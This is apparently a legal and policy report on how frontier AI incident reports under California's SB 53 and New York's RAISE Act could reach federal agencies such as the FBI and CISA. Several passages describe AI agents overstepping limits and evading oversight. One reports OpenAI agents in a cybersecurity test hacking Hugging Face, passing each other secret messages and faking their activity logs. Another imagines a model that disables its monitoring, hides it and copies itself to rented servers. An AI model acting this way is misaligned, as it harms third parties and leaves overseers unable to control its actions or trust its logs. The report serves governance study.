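# The missing federal recipient for frontier AI incident reports in the United States

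## What must frontier developers report, and to whom?

In the United States, state laws create the duty to report serious safety incidents involving the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. California has imposed this duty since 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-model laws that include incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). No federal statute names an agency to receive the reports. Yet most of the bodies that could respond to a serious incident, for instance by pursuing hackers across state lines or warning hospitals around the country, are federal. A developer's report therefore goes to a state office that can do little about the incident itself, and that office decides whether to pass the report to federal agencies.

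California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of it on 19 December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the amendments in between brought key definitions into line with California's. The two statutes now list the same reportable incidents almost word for word.

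Only California's reporting requirement is in force in December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Illinois will require reports within 72 hours to a state agency and the state's Attorney General, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Which companies the duty covers

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data that can do many different tasks) trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a developer can exceed the threshold by training an older model further. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million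 in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue, but the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large ones. A well-funded laboratory with few sales could therefore train a frontier model and face no penalty under SB 53 for failing to report an incident. New York's penalty clause, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), also applies only to large developers.

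### What counts as a critical safety incident

The event that a developer must report is a "critical safety incident", and that term leans on another one, "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to be doing one of these things in the incident:

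- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes some risks, including those from lawful federal activity and from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

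SB 53 then lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behavior), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
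4. A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Weight theft and loss of control therefore count only if somebody dies or is injured. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident, even if the company or the government found it alarming. On the natural reading of the second item, a model that escaped control and did purely financial damage would count only if the damage exceeded $1 billion or the model had also deceived its developer. Only the deception item covers near misses, and a company's lawyers could dispute how its two qualifiers apply.

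SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a broader definition that also covers weight theft that causes property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects when they take concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but it does not expand what the company must report.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives California's reports, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53 reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most of the definition plainly did not fit, since there were no known injuries and nothing like $1 billion in damage. Whether the deception part fit is less clear, because the same article describes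 agents that left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs during a test of hacking skill.

OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law later that month, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower SB 53, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

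### Deadlines, contents and penalties

The two states differ most on timing. New York's deadlines are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
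| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | Determination that an incident occurred, or knowledge of facts that support a reasonable belief in one |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer's failure to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
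| Annual summary of incidents | From 2027 | From 2028 |

New York's reporting period is shorter than California's and can start earlier. A reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start it, so a company cannot delay the deadline by prolonging its internal investigation. California's SB 53 does not define "discovering", which gives developers more room to decide when their 15 days begin.

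The 24-hour rule requires the developer to tell "an authority" that suits the incident, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, but doesn't name a specific agency. The authority could be the FBI, so a report might reach the federal government, but only if the developer judges a federal body to be the right authority.

Law firms also differ on how the emergency rule fits with the ordinary 72-hour report. Davis Polk says New York's 72-hour limit shrinks to 24 hours in an emergency. Wiley treats the two as separate duties, so a developer that has already called the police still owes DFS a report within 72 hours. Wiley's reading seems better, because the police have no stated duty to tell DFS about the emergency call. But the statute makes the 72-hour duty "subject to" the emergency rule, which gives Davis Polk's reading some support.

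The report itself can be very short. Both states require the reporting form to cover:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement of what happened;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Neither list includes the name of the model, technical logs, whether the danger is continuing, or which other authorities already know. A developer that learns more after filing may send an amended report, but neither statute requires it to. This seems a serious weakness given the 72-hour deadline, because early reports of a complicated failure are often wrong. New York's office can at least address this, since the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the final act, authorizes it to consider further requirements by regulation, including information from after an incident.

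Members of the public can file reports in both states. Each office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. California also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the computing threshold.

California's maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for any larger company. In both states, the Attorney General is responsible for suing to collect penalties. The RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

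### The two receiving offices

Cal OES coordinates California's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Its reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, sits under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center and links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can file incident reports confidentially. Large developers also use the portal to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, which they must do every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

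Cal OES reviews developers' reports and may pass them to other parts of government, including the federal government. It may also accept a suitable federal reporting standard in place of California's, and it must produce an annual summary for the legislature and the governor. SB 53 gives it no power to demand documents, inspect a developer's systems, fine anyone or order a company to take a model offline.

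Cal OES also has to work out how to sort the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, counts how incident information is triaged among the early design choices that will shape California's handling of AI risk for years. It also warns that the state will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

The number of reports Cal OES has received has not been published. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, as CalMatters pointed out, and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. That summary will be anonymized and aggregated, so readers will not learn whose models were involved. The count could well be zero because the reporting threshold is so high.

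New York gave the job to its financial regulator, DFS. The RAISE Act creates an office there that answers to the superintendent of financial services. Davis Polk noted after the governor signed the final version that the office did not yet have a name. On paper, it will have more powers than Cal OES. It can write regulations to implement the act. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with it, renewed at least every two years, that identifies their major owners and three contact people. The primary contact must handle inquiries from the office and other government bodies, which could matter a good deal when an incident report comes in. After a hearing, the office can itself fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected.

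Large developers will also pay for the New York office in proportional shares, a charge that SB 53 does not impose. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the policy report that influenced SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effectiveness depends heavily on the agencies that enforce it and the resources they get. New York's funding arrangement partly addresses that concern. However, the office's own sanctions concern filings and fees, and the act does not let it shut down a model or direct the response to an incident.

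### Receiving a report and acting on it

Suppose a frontier model running inside its developer's own systems disables its monitoring, hides having done so, and copies itself to rented servers in three other states. The developer discovers this and concludes that the deception qualifies as a critical safety incident. If nobody's life seems to be in immediate danger, the developer has 15 days to tell Cal OES.

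A reviewer in California learns from the report the date of the event, why it qualifies, a short description, and that it involved internal use. The reviewer can call the company, but SB 53 does not require it to answer questions. The law also gives Cal OES no way to make the server companies preserve evidence or disconnect the machines. That requires investigators and courts with authority where the servers are, which will often mean federal ones when the servers are in several states. The reviewer can do little more than send them the report. If the developer had filed on day 40 instead, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to $1 million for the late report, but the penalty would not have shut down the servers.

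California's legislature found that reporting enables government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. The matching sentence in New York's act has only "monitor effectively". The difference may be only editorial, but New York's wording is closer to what receiving a report achieves by itself.

A state can also act without receiving a report. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and sued the company on 16 November 2026, four months after the attack. The state alleges that OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" and that the company misled the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta's office could bring the case because it has investigative powers and access to the courts. Cal OES had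 already placed the incident below the reporting threshold.

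## Can California and New York pass a confidential report to a federal agency?

Both states can pass a report to the federal government, but neither is required to. SB 53 lets Cal OES or the state's Attorney General send an incident report to the federal government, and from 1 January 2027 the RAISE Act will let the new DFS office do the same. Neither law names a federal agency or sets a deadline for sending.

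### California's clause

Section 22757.13(e) of California's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, lets "the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services" (Cal OES) pass a report to a federal agency. Either can do so without the other's agreement. Cal OES will decide whether to pass on most company reports, because developers file with it and the section doesn't require the office to send copies to the Attorney General.

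The clause covers critical safety incident reports and the whistleblower reports that SB 53 allows certain safety staff at frontier developers to make. It leaves out large developers' quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. A federal agency might be more interested in a summary warning that an unreleased model had begun to evade its controls than in many incident reports, but Cal OES would need some other legal basis to send the summary.

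The provision uses the words "may transmit". Under Section 19 of the same code, "may" is permissive and "shall" is mandatory. A court might correct an official who refused to send a report for an absurd reason, but it could not treat sending as an obligation.

California's statute allows confidential reports to be shared with the Legislature, the Governor, "the federal government, or appropriate state agencies". Any federal body seems to qualify. The list omits cities, foreign governments and companies that an escaped model might be attacking. It is unclear whether New York's DFS counts as an appropriate state agency, since a California statute would normally mean California's own agencies.

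The only mandatory part of the clause is that officials "shall strongly consider" risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security "when transmitting reports". This duty applies only when an official forwards a report, not when an official withholds one. Public safety and national security can also be reasons to send a report quickly, and an official could read the clause that way. The clause doesn't require a written finding, redactions or notice to the developer, and it's hard to see how anyone could prove that an official had considered a risk but not strongly enough.

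### New York's clause

New York's version (section 1422 on the New York State Senate's website) gives the power only to the DFS office. It may send reports to "other governmental entities at their discretion", which is broader than California's list and would include other states and cities. It may also send the summaries of internal-use risk that California's clause leaves out.

The New York office's suggested considerations are the severity of the incident, any continuing risk, legal obligations, the need to coordinate with other bodies, and the availability of information. Most of these are reasons to share. The office also "may consider", "at its discretion", the four secrecy and security risks from California's law. A New York official therefore starts from how bad the incident is and who else needs to know, while a California official starts from what could go wrong if the report leaked.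 This difference could matter in a borderline case, although both officials remain free not to share the report.

New York requires its office to consider sending reports to the state Attorney General "as appropriate", but does not require it to consider sending them to any federal agency.

DFS could fill some of the gap by regulation. Section 1429, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), lets the office consider additional reporting requirements, including "sharing plans and protocols". The phrase is loosely drafted and might refer to plans that developers file rather than the office's own. On either reading, DFS could make a rule specifying in advance which federal office should be told about an incident. California's section 22757.13 grants no comparable rulemaking power, but Cal OES could adopt an internal procedure without it.

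Both laws also let a developer comply by following a federal reporting standard if the state has accepted that standard in place of its own, so the state would not need to forward reports. Under New York's law, but not California's, the state would still receive a copy of any report the standard requires, at the same time as the federal authorities.

### What keeps a report confidential

Incident reports held by Cal OES are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors have no right under the Act to see them. Such an exemption generally allows an agency to withhold a record but does not forbid the agency to release it. SB 53 is stricter about "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", which Cal OES must restrict to personnel with a specific need to know. This rule appears alongside the provision on quarterly summaries, but read literally it would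 also cover an incident report about a model running inside its developer's systems. It is unclear whether an FBI agent could count as such personnel.

California can give a report to a federal agency without losing the report's exemption from public disclosure. Under section 7921.505 of the state's Government Code, an agency that discloses an exempt record to a member of the public generally waives the exemption, but not if it discloses the record to a government agency that agrees to keep it confidential. Cal OES would therefore be wise to get that agreement before sending a report. A one-page template would be enough, and officials could negotiate it before an incident.

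New York's records law likewise exempts reports that the DFS office holds. Under the RAISE Act, a report stays exempt after the office sends it to another governmental entity. This protects a copy at the State Police or the Attorney General's office, but not one at the FBI, because New York's records law doesn't apply to federal agencies.

Under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. A state's secrecy rule is not enough to exempt a report, because FOIA's exemption for records protected by another statute requires a federal statute. Congress wrote such protection for cyber incident reports under CIRCIA, but it has written none specifically for AI incident reports that a state forwards.

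An agency would probably turn first to Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether that assurance is required. A developer that files through California's portal has an assurance from California but not from the FBI, which is another reason to get a written promise when the report is transferred.

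The word "commercial" could also cause trouble. In a 2023 case about suppliers of execution drugs, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that information isn't commercial merely because its release could hurt a business. Details of how a company trains its model would probably count as commercial, but an account of how the model deceived its overseers might not, even if releasing it would embarrass the company.

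Exemption 7 covers records that the government has compiled for law enforcement, if their release would cause one of several harms, such as interfering with a case. A report that began as a routine state filing can qualify, because the Supreme Court held in *John Doe Agency v. John Doe Corp.* (1989) that the government need only have compiled the record for law enforcement by the time it answers the request. The exemption would be much more useful to the FBI than to a technical agency with no investigation under way. Where the harm is interference with a case, the protection lasts only while the case is pending or likely. FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold records from Congress.

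Even if a report is kept from the public, the developer has little protection against enforcement. Neither transmission clause restricts what a federal agency may do with a report, so a regulator could use one to open a case. That prospect is realistic. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, notes reports from 30 September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

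An exemption from public records requests also does not create a privilege in court. Someone who sues a developer can demand the company's own copy of the report in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. The RAISE Act does not create a right to sue, but it leaves existing rights and remedies intact, according to the text reproduced by IRMI, an insurance publisher. California officials could resist a subpoena for their copy under the state's privilege for information that officials acquire in confidence, and a judge would weigh confidentiality against the need for the evidence. If federal prosecutors used the report to charge someone with stealing model weights, the defense might be entitled to parts of it. How courts will apply these rules to AI incident reports is unsettled.

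### Existing routes to federal agencies

California's most promising route to a federal agency is through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, under which Cal OES runs the reporting portal. Section 8586.5 of the Government Code includes the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard among the center's members. It also directs the center to work closely and share cyber threat information with the federal government's cybersecurity operations center, whose functions now belong to CISA.

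If an incident involves hacking, this comes close to a duty to tell CISA. It wouldn't clearly apply if a model had given someone expert help with a pathogen. Membership of the center doesn't entitle an FBI agent to read SB 53 reports, though it does mean Cal OES staff should know which agent to call.

The states could also share a report through a fusion center, a state or local office where police and analysts pool intelligence with federal agencies, which often post staff there. California has a State Threat Assessment Center and several regional centers, and the New York State Police run the New York State Intelligence Center. These centers regularly handle sensitive material, and some of their staff have security clearances, so they could handle a report that a foreign government may have stolen a model's weights. However, they usually investigate terrorism and organized crime, and their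 analysts may never have dealt with a report about an AI model.

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) has too many members to be a good place to send a confidential report about one company. State and local governments use it to exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs it, CISA stopped funding it in 2025, and Cal OES now sponsors free enrollment for public bodies in California. The network could be very useful a day after the report, for circulating a short warning that omits the company's name and lists the server addresses to block.

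An official at Cal OES or DFS can still phone the nearest FBI field office, which is probably the fastest route for a state. A developer can do the same without waiting for the state. If the developer wants to hand over a user's private messages, federal privacy law applies. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) points out that the Stored Communications Act permits companies to make such disclosures in emergencies but does not require them to.

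*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research organization LawAI, explains that the law also protects covered safety staff who take a qualifying concern directly to "a federal authority". LawAI adds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee with evidence would therefore have to guess which agency to contact.

There appears to be no published procedure for using any of these routes for AI incidents. Cal OES's reporting page explains how to submit a report but not where it goes afterwards. No agreement between a federal agency and either Cal OES or DFS seems to be public, and there is no public account of Cal OES forwarding an SB 53 report. That absence is weak evidence, because the reports are confidential and neither state's annual summary has to count the reports passed to federal agencies. Cal OES may also have had nothing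 to forward.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a review that grades governments' arrangements for AI risk, treats formal arrangements for referring incident information between institutions as a separate criterion from having a reporting channel or a legal duty to report. California has a channel and a duty, and its officials are legally allowed to share information, but no working arrangement with the federal government is public.

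California's plans to revise SB 53 have also given little attention to forwarding reports. In September 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) commissioned recommendations on four specific subjects, none of which was forwarding reports. One was a wider definition of reportable incidents that would cover loss of control. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarized the resulting proposals in November. They would expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown, but the summary does not mention federal notification. If the legislature adopts the wider definition alone, Cal OES will receive more reports without a clearer idea of when to share them.

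### One report, day by day

In the earlier example, a model copied itself to rented servers in three other states. Suppose one of those servers is in New York, both laws apply, and the developer's engineers find the copies on Monday, 1 March 2027. They already have good reason to believe this is a critical safety incident, but they see no immediate danger to life.

| Day | California | New York |
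|---|---|---|
| 0 (1 March) | The 15-day period starts. The developer may file at once, and Cal OES may forward the report the same day | The 72-hour period starts. The developer may file at once, and DFS may forward the report the same day |
| 3 (4 March) | No report due yet | Last day to file with DFS |
| 15 (16 March) | Last day to file with Cal OES | DFS may have forwarded the report, or may still be holding it |
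| After filing | No deadline for reviewing or forwarding | No deadline for reviewing or forwarding |
| Next annual summary (2028) | Anonymized summary goes to the Legislature and the Governor | Anonymized summary goes to the governor and legislative leaders |

A federal agency could learn of the incident through either state as early as day 0, or it might never learn of it, because both offices could lawfully keep the report forever. Each office must review the report, but the review can end with only an internal note. A federal official who read the annual summaries might eventually notice that an incident of this kind had happened.

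New York's shorter deadline could speed up reporting in both states. DFS would have the report by day 3 and could call the FBI and Cal OES that afternoon, twelve days before California's deadline. A developer that has already written the report for New York also has little reason to wait another twelve days before filing in California. This assumes the developer accepts that it had a "reasonable belief" on 1 March. If it argues that it reached one only after a week of forensic work, New York's deadline falls a week later.

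Now suppose that on day 6 the engineers discover one of the copies interfering with a hospital's systems. Under the 24-hour rule, the developer must tell an appropriate authority by day 7. A California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill described this as a report to law enforcement, although the final text allows other authorities as well. If the developer called the FBI, the federal government would learn of the incident immediately. Calling the hospital's local police department would also satisfy the rule, if that was an appropriate authority, but the federal government would then depend on the police to pass the report on.

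Whenever the report arrives, the federal agency may receive only the four items on the state form. Neither clause requires the developer to answer the agency's follow-up questions, so an agency without its own power to compel answers would have to rely on the developer to give them voluntarily.

### Should sending the report be a duty?

Security is one reason to give an office discretion over sharing reports. A good incident report partly describes how to defeat a laboratory's defenses, and every additional copy could be stolen. Federal agencies have lost very sensitive files before. In a theft that came to light in 2015, hackers took millions of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. An office with discretion can remove details before it sends a report, or wait until the developer has fixed the vulnerability.

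Companies may also be reluctant to report candidly. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a frank account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to people trying to prevent the next failure. Both states require only a short and plain statement, so a company worried about liability can comply while revealing very little. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, also warns that companies may under-report when they fear exposing intellectual property.

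The candor argument is weaker in California than it first appears. The Attorney General, who can forward reports to Washington, also enforces SB 53 and is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as Huo reported. A developer that fears enforcement therefore has good reason to write cautiously even if no federal agency sees its report. Federal transfer adds enforcers with nationwide powers, so it has some further effect on candor, but most of the effect probably exists already.

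The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are distinct tools, and that treating them as one produces mechanisms that work badly. A report due after 15 days does look more useful for later study than as an urgent warning. Still, when no law requires an urgent warning outside life-threatening emergencies, the report may be the first any government hears of the problem.

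Advocates of a duty can point to the day-by-day example, in which federal investigators could go uninformed indefinitely without anyone breaking the law. Discretion also allows politics to influence the decision. Newsom has accused the federal government of a "reckless failure" to oversee AI, and Cal OES is part of his office. There's no sign that this dispute has affected a report, but a developer or hospital shouldn't have to wonder whether it might, and a fixed rule would remove that doubt.

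Volume is a weak objection for now, because the reporting threshold is so high that forwarding every report would hardly overwhelm a federal agency. That could change if California broadens its definition.

Aviation offers some evidence that mandatory reports can still be candid. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites a European Union regulation that requires safety occurrences to be reported, removes identifying details, and avoids punishing the people who report them. California and New York could copy the reporting requirement more easily than the protections, because they would need Congress to bind federal prosecutors or amend FOIA.

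Congress may not be able to order the states to forward the reports. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local police run background checks on gun buyers, but it left open whether Congress can require states only to supply information. A federal duty would be less open to this challenge if it applied directly to the developers. Otherwise the states would have to amend their own laws.

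Most of the arguments for discretion concern a report's contents and are much weaker against telling a federal agency that the report exists. A modest state amendment could leave Cal OES and DFS free to withhold the report but require them to call a named federal contact the day it arrives and give the developer's name and a rough description of the danger. In the March example, the FBI would then know by day 3 whom to ask, even if DFS never sent it the report.

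## Which federal agencies could act on a report, and with what powers?

A federal agency that learns of an AI incident can use only the powers it already has, and Congress wrote nearly all of them for purposes other than AI. The FBI investigates crimes and foreign spying, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects computer systems, and each sector regulator oversees its own industry. The theft of model weights falls well within these roles, but a model's escape from its developer's control may fall outside all of them.

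### The FBI

The FBI can move fastest if someone may have broken a federal law or a foreign government may be involved. Agents can open a preliminary investigation based on an allegation, so a report from Cal OES or DFS would usually be enough. To search premises or read stored files, they normally need a warrant, which requires probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime.

On the day the FBI heard about the rented servers in the March example, agents could, without a judge's approval, require the server companies to preserve their records for 90 days. With a warrant, which a judge can grant within hours in an urgent case, they could copy the files or seize the machines. They could also ask the companies to suspend the customer. A hosting company can generally do this when a customer breaches its terms of service, and a call from the FBI would probably persuade it to.

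Copies on hacked computers with many different owners would be harder to remove. Judges can authorize agents to enter such computers remotely, and in 2021 the FBI used this power to delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange servers. But a remote-search warrant can generally cover computers outside the judge's district only if someone has concealed where the computers are, or if the damaged computers are in at least five districts. If the copies were in three or four districts, agents might need a separate warrant for each district.

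A bigger legal difficulty is intent. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally misuse computers. If a model broke into a system without anyone telling it to, there may be no one who violated the law. This probably wouldn't stop an investigation at the start, when agents couldn't yet know whether an employee or an outsider had deliberately released the model. But the grounds for further warrants would weaken as the evidence pointed to an accident.

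Weight theft is a much easier case because it would usually be trade secret theft, or economic espionage if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government, and neither crime requires anyone to have been injured. Prosecutors have used both laws against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers. The FBI also leads counterintelligence inside the United States. It can seek a secret court order to monitor a suspected foreign agent, and in an emergency the Attorney General can approve the monitoring first and apply to the court within seven days.

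If someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, the FBI would have a clear role. Developing or acquiring a pathogen for use as a weapon is a federal crime, and so is attempting it. In an emergency, agents can seize the material without a warrant.

None of these powers covers AI models as such. The FBI can investigate the person who misused a model, but it can't order the developer to repair a safeguard or stop selling access.

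### CISA

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, mainly warns of threats and helps victims. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) describes its work after an attack as "asset response", which includes giving victims technical help, finding others with the same weakness and assessing how the damage could spread. In the first days of the March incident, CISA could offer technicians to the affected hospital and circulate the addresses of servers to block.

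Any organization can already report to CISA voluntarily. The agency revised its online form in November 2026 so that analysts can link attacks on different victims and warn other likely targets, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026). The form asks whether the incident involved malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A developer whose model had acted on its own would have to choose the closest category, which might well be "insider threat".

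CISA has no general power to order a private company to stop what it is doing. Its binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies. In December 2020, it ordered those agencies to disconnect compromised SolarWinds software. It could probably order them to disconnect a compromised AI model too, but this would end only the agencies' use of it. CISA can also subpoena internet providers to identify the owner of a vulnerable system linked to critical infrastructure, so that it can warn the owner.

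CISA's capacity is also a concern. In *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, Geller (2026) described an agency still rebuilding its workforce in September while it finished a major reporting rule.

### What CIRCIA will require

That rule implements the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. CIRCIA is the federal law closest to the missing AI reporting duty, because it names a recipient, sets deadlines and requires the recipient to pass reports on. Its reporting duties begin only when the final rule takes effect.

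Under section 681b of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, a covered entity will have to report a covered cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. It will have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too minor to report. Unlike the state laws, CIRCIA also requires prompt updates when substantial new information emerges, until the entity tells CISA that the incident is over.

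A CIRCIA report must also contain much more than the short state forms. Where the information is available, it must describe the affected systems and what they do, the vulnerabilities the attacker exploited, the defenses in place and the attacker's methods, and name a contact at the company.

CISA then has 24 hours to make the report available to other appropriate federal agencies, and the President or a designee decides which ones. If CIRCIA applied to the March incident, CISA would have the report by 4 March and the other agencies by 5 March, regardless of what the state offices did with their reports.

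Once the rule takes effect, section 681g of the U.S. Code will also require any federal agency that receives a cyber incident report "from an entity" to send it to CISA within 24 hours. If Cal OES forwarded a report of hacking to the FBI, the FBI would therefore arguably have to share it with CISA by the next day. But "entity" is vague and may not include a state office that is only passing on someone else's report.

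CIRCIA removes most of the confidentiality problems that a state-forwarded report would face. CIRCIA reports are exempt from FOIA and state public records laws. Litigants can't use a report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence, but they can still demand the underlying logs. Regulators generally can't base enforcement against the company on information obtained only from its report. However, the law allows criminal investigators to use reports to prosecute offenses arising from the incident.

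A company that fails to report can lose some of this protection. If CISA has reason to believe that a covered entity has not reported an incident, it can request information, and its director can issue a subpoena if the entity does not answer adequately within 72 hours. Under section 681d of the U.S. Code, a court can punish refusal to comply with the subpoena as contempt, and CISA may give the subpoenaed information to prosecutors or regulators to use against the company. CIRCIA sets no fine for failing to report. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*, notes that federal contractors could also face suspension or debarment from government work.

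The CIRCIA rule has been delayed repeatedly. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025, and then missed targets in May and September 2026. A lapse in Homeland Security funding pushed public meetings on the rule from the spring to June (Inside Privacy, *CISA announces revised schedule of town halls for CIRCIA rulemaking*, 2026). The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Such a review can take up to 90 days, which would run to 30 December, but the earlier delays make that date unreliable.

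### Would CIRCIA cover a frontier developer?

CISA's final rule would probably cover large frontier AI developers if it resembles the proposal. CISA proposed to cover any entity in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is larger than a small business, along with smaller entities that meet a sector-specific test. AI is not one of the 16 sectors, but information technology is, and CISA reads the sectors very broadly. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* quotes CISA's view that "the overwhelming majority of entities in the United States" belong to at least one. When CISA made the proposal, a software publisher stopped being a small business at $47 million in annual revenue, so any software company above SB 53's $500 million threshold would easily exceed the small-business limit.

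CISA may drop the size test. A technology trade group objected that the proposal could sweep in companies that aren't really critical infrastructure, according to Fisher Phillips' *Silicon Valley Snapshot on Looming Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that many speakers at the June meetings wanted CISA to drop the test, but that the agency made no commitment.

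Without the size test, the proposal would still cover developers that knowingly provide information technology to the federal government or sell software with privileged access to computing resources, which includes many AI agents. These criteria could apply to small laboratories that face no penalty under SB 53.

Developers that sell to the government may get a second reporting duty. According to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026), rules nearing completion would require contractors to report within 72 hours any breach involving "controlled unclassified information". That category covers sensitive government information, so it would not normally include a commercial model's weights.

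CIRCIA requires a covered developer to report an incident only if it actually jeopardizes information or an information system without lawful authority, and the effect is substantial. Section 681 of the U.S. Code excludes an event that only threatens such harm, even if the danger is imminent.

The theft of a frontier model's weights would almost certainly qualify as a substantial loss of confidentiality. CIRCIA would therefore cover thefts that cause no injury, which SB 53 does not cover.

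If a user persuades a model to help with a biological weapon, for example by explaining how to make a pathogen more dangerous, no computer has been compromised and the developer's network is working normally. The developer therefore has no cyber incident to report, and CISA has no basis for a subpoena. The same would be true if a model lied to its developer in conversation or gave patients lethal advice.

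Loss of control is harder to classify. A model that disabled its developer's monitoring would damage the integrity of the developer's systems, and the proposal covers such effects "regardless of cause". But the company could argue that this was a malfunction, since its own software was running on its own servers with its permission.

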